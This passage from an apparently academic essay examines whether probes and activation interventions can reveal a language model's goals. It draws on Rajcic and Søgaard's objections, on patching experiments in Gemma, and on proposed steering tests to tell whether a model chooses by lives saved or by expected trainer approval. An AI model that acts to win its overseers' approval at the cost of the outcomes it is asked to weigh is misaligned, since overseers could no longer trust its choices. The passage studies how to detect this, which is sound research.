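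Armstrong answers by adding assumptions about what preferences are like, such as that they should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives. By this standard, the direction in Gemma looks more like a belief, because one sentence about cheese is enough to change its reading for a task. Someone could reply that the sentence creates a new character with its own lasting preferences. We can't use the activations to choose between these descriptions, because the descriptions differ on what counts as one agent.

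A commenter on *Learning human preferences* asks why a preference should be part of the algorithm. It might instead be a quantity that observers calculate from many parts of the algorithm but the agent never computes. Another commenter points out that separating preferences from the rest can still make an agent much easier to describe. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends, an observer who describes each team's target goal separately from how it plays only has to change the target goal.

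Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that probes and behavioural measures both rely on someone being able to list the possible goals and specify each one precisely. The persona study illustrates the problem. A probe can only learn the labels it is given, and Gilg and colleagues trained theirs on utilities fitted to forced choices. If the model made those choices according to expected approval, the utilities measured expected approval, and the probe learned to predict that.

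Rajcic and Søgaard add two objections that apply only to examining a system's internals. Different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by different means, so a probe trained on one may fail on another. A goal can also depend on the agent's surroundings. If a mouse looks for something yellow in a maze where only the cheese is yellow, an observer may reasonably say that it is after the cheese, even though its brain need not represent cheese.

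Rajcic and Søgaard support the first objection with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that these probes couldn't identify the task from raw weights. The weights determine how each network classifies every input, so a researcher could probably have identified the task by running the network on a few examples.

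They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it, not an objective property of the system. They accept that such measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions. This conclusion places a reasonable limit on claims to have found a system's goal, but it is less of a problem for testing whether a well-defined property changes a choice.

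### What interventions add

A researcher can define the number of lives in an option, or the option's place in a list, without a theory of goals, and can check a probe for either one against the prompt. The researcher can then change the representation while keeping the prompt the same, to test whether the representation affects the answer.

In a similar test of place and label, Gilg and colleagues copied the activations from the end of a prompt listing two tasks into a prompt listing the same tasks in the opposite order. In a sample of 200 orderings, this reversed Gemma's choice about 84% of the time. The rate was still about 75% when they changed the labels from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2", so the copied signal depended little on the letter. It fell to about 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones.

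They infer that these activations carry two signals, one for the chosen task's position and one for the task itself. The 31% is good evidence for the first, because the preferred task was no longer there to choose. The second is less certain. If Gemma prefers the same task in both orders, copying a signal that identified the task should not have reversed the choice. The experiment also concerns the last stage of the decision. Gemma may choose a task for its content and then store the choice as a position, since it needs the position to write its answer.

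For the question about the ten people, a researcher could train one probe to read the number of lives each option saves and another to read how much the model expects its trainers to approve. The researcher would then steer along each direction without changing the prompt:

| Change to the activations | Model that chooses by lives | Model that chooses by approval |
|---|---|---|
| More approval for taking the money | still saves the ten people | takes the money |
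| Fewer lives saved by option A | may take the money | may take the money |

The first change is more informative. The second may affect both models, because a model that chooses by approval probably uses the number of lives to estimate what its trainers would think. The second change would be informative only if the researcher held the represented approval constant while lowering the represented number of lives.

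Training the two probes requires questions where lives and approval point to different answers, as does a good behavioural test. Without such questions, both probes could learn the same direction. The researcher would also have to check that steering one property doesn't change the other, because the direction in Gemma affected many kinds of behaviour. Steering can also force a choice that the model would never ordinarily make, so the researcher should replace the represented approval with a neutral value and see whether the model's usual answers change.

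If the first change made the model take the money, the researcher would know that the model's representation of its trainers' approval can determine its answer. The model might want the approval, or it might treat it as evidence about which option is better. To find out which, the researcher could make the model regard its trainers' judgement as less reliable. The model should then give their approval less weight only if it was treating that approval as evidence.
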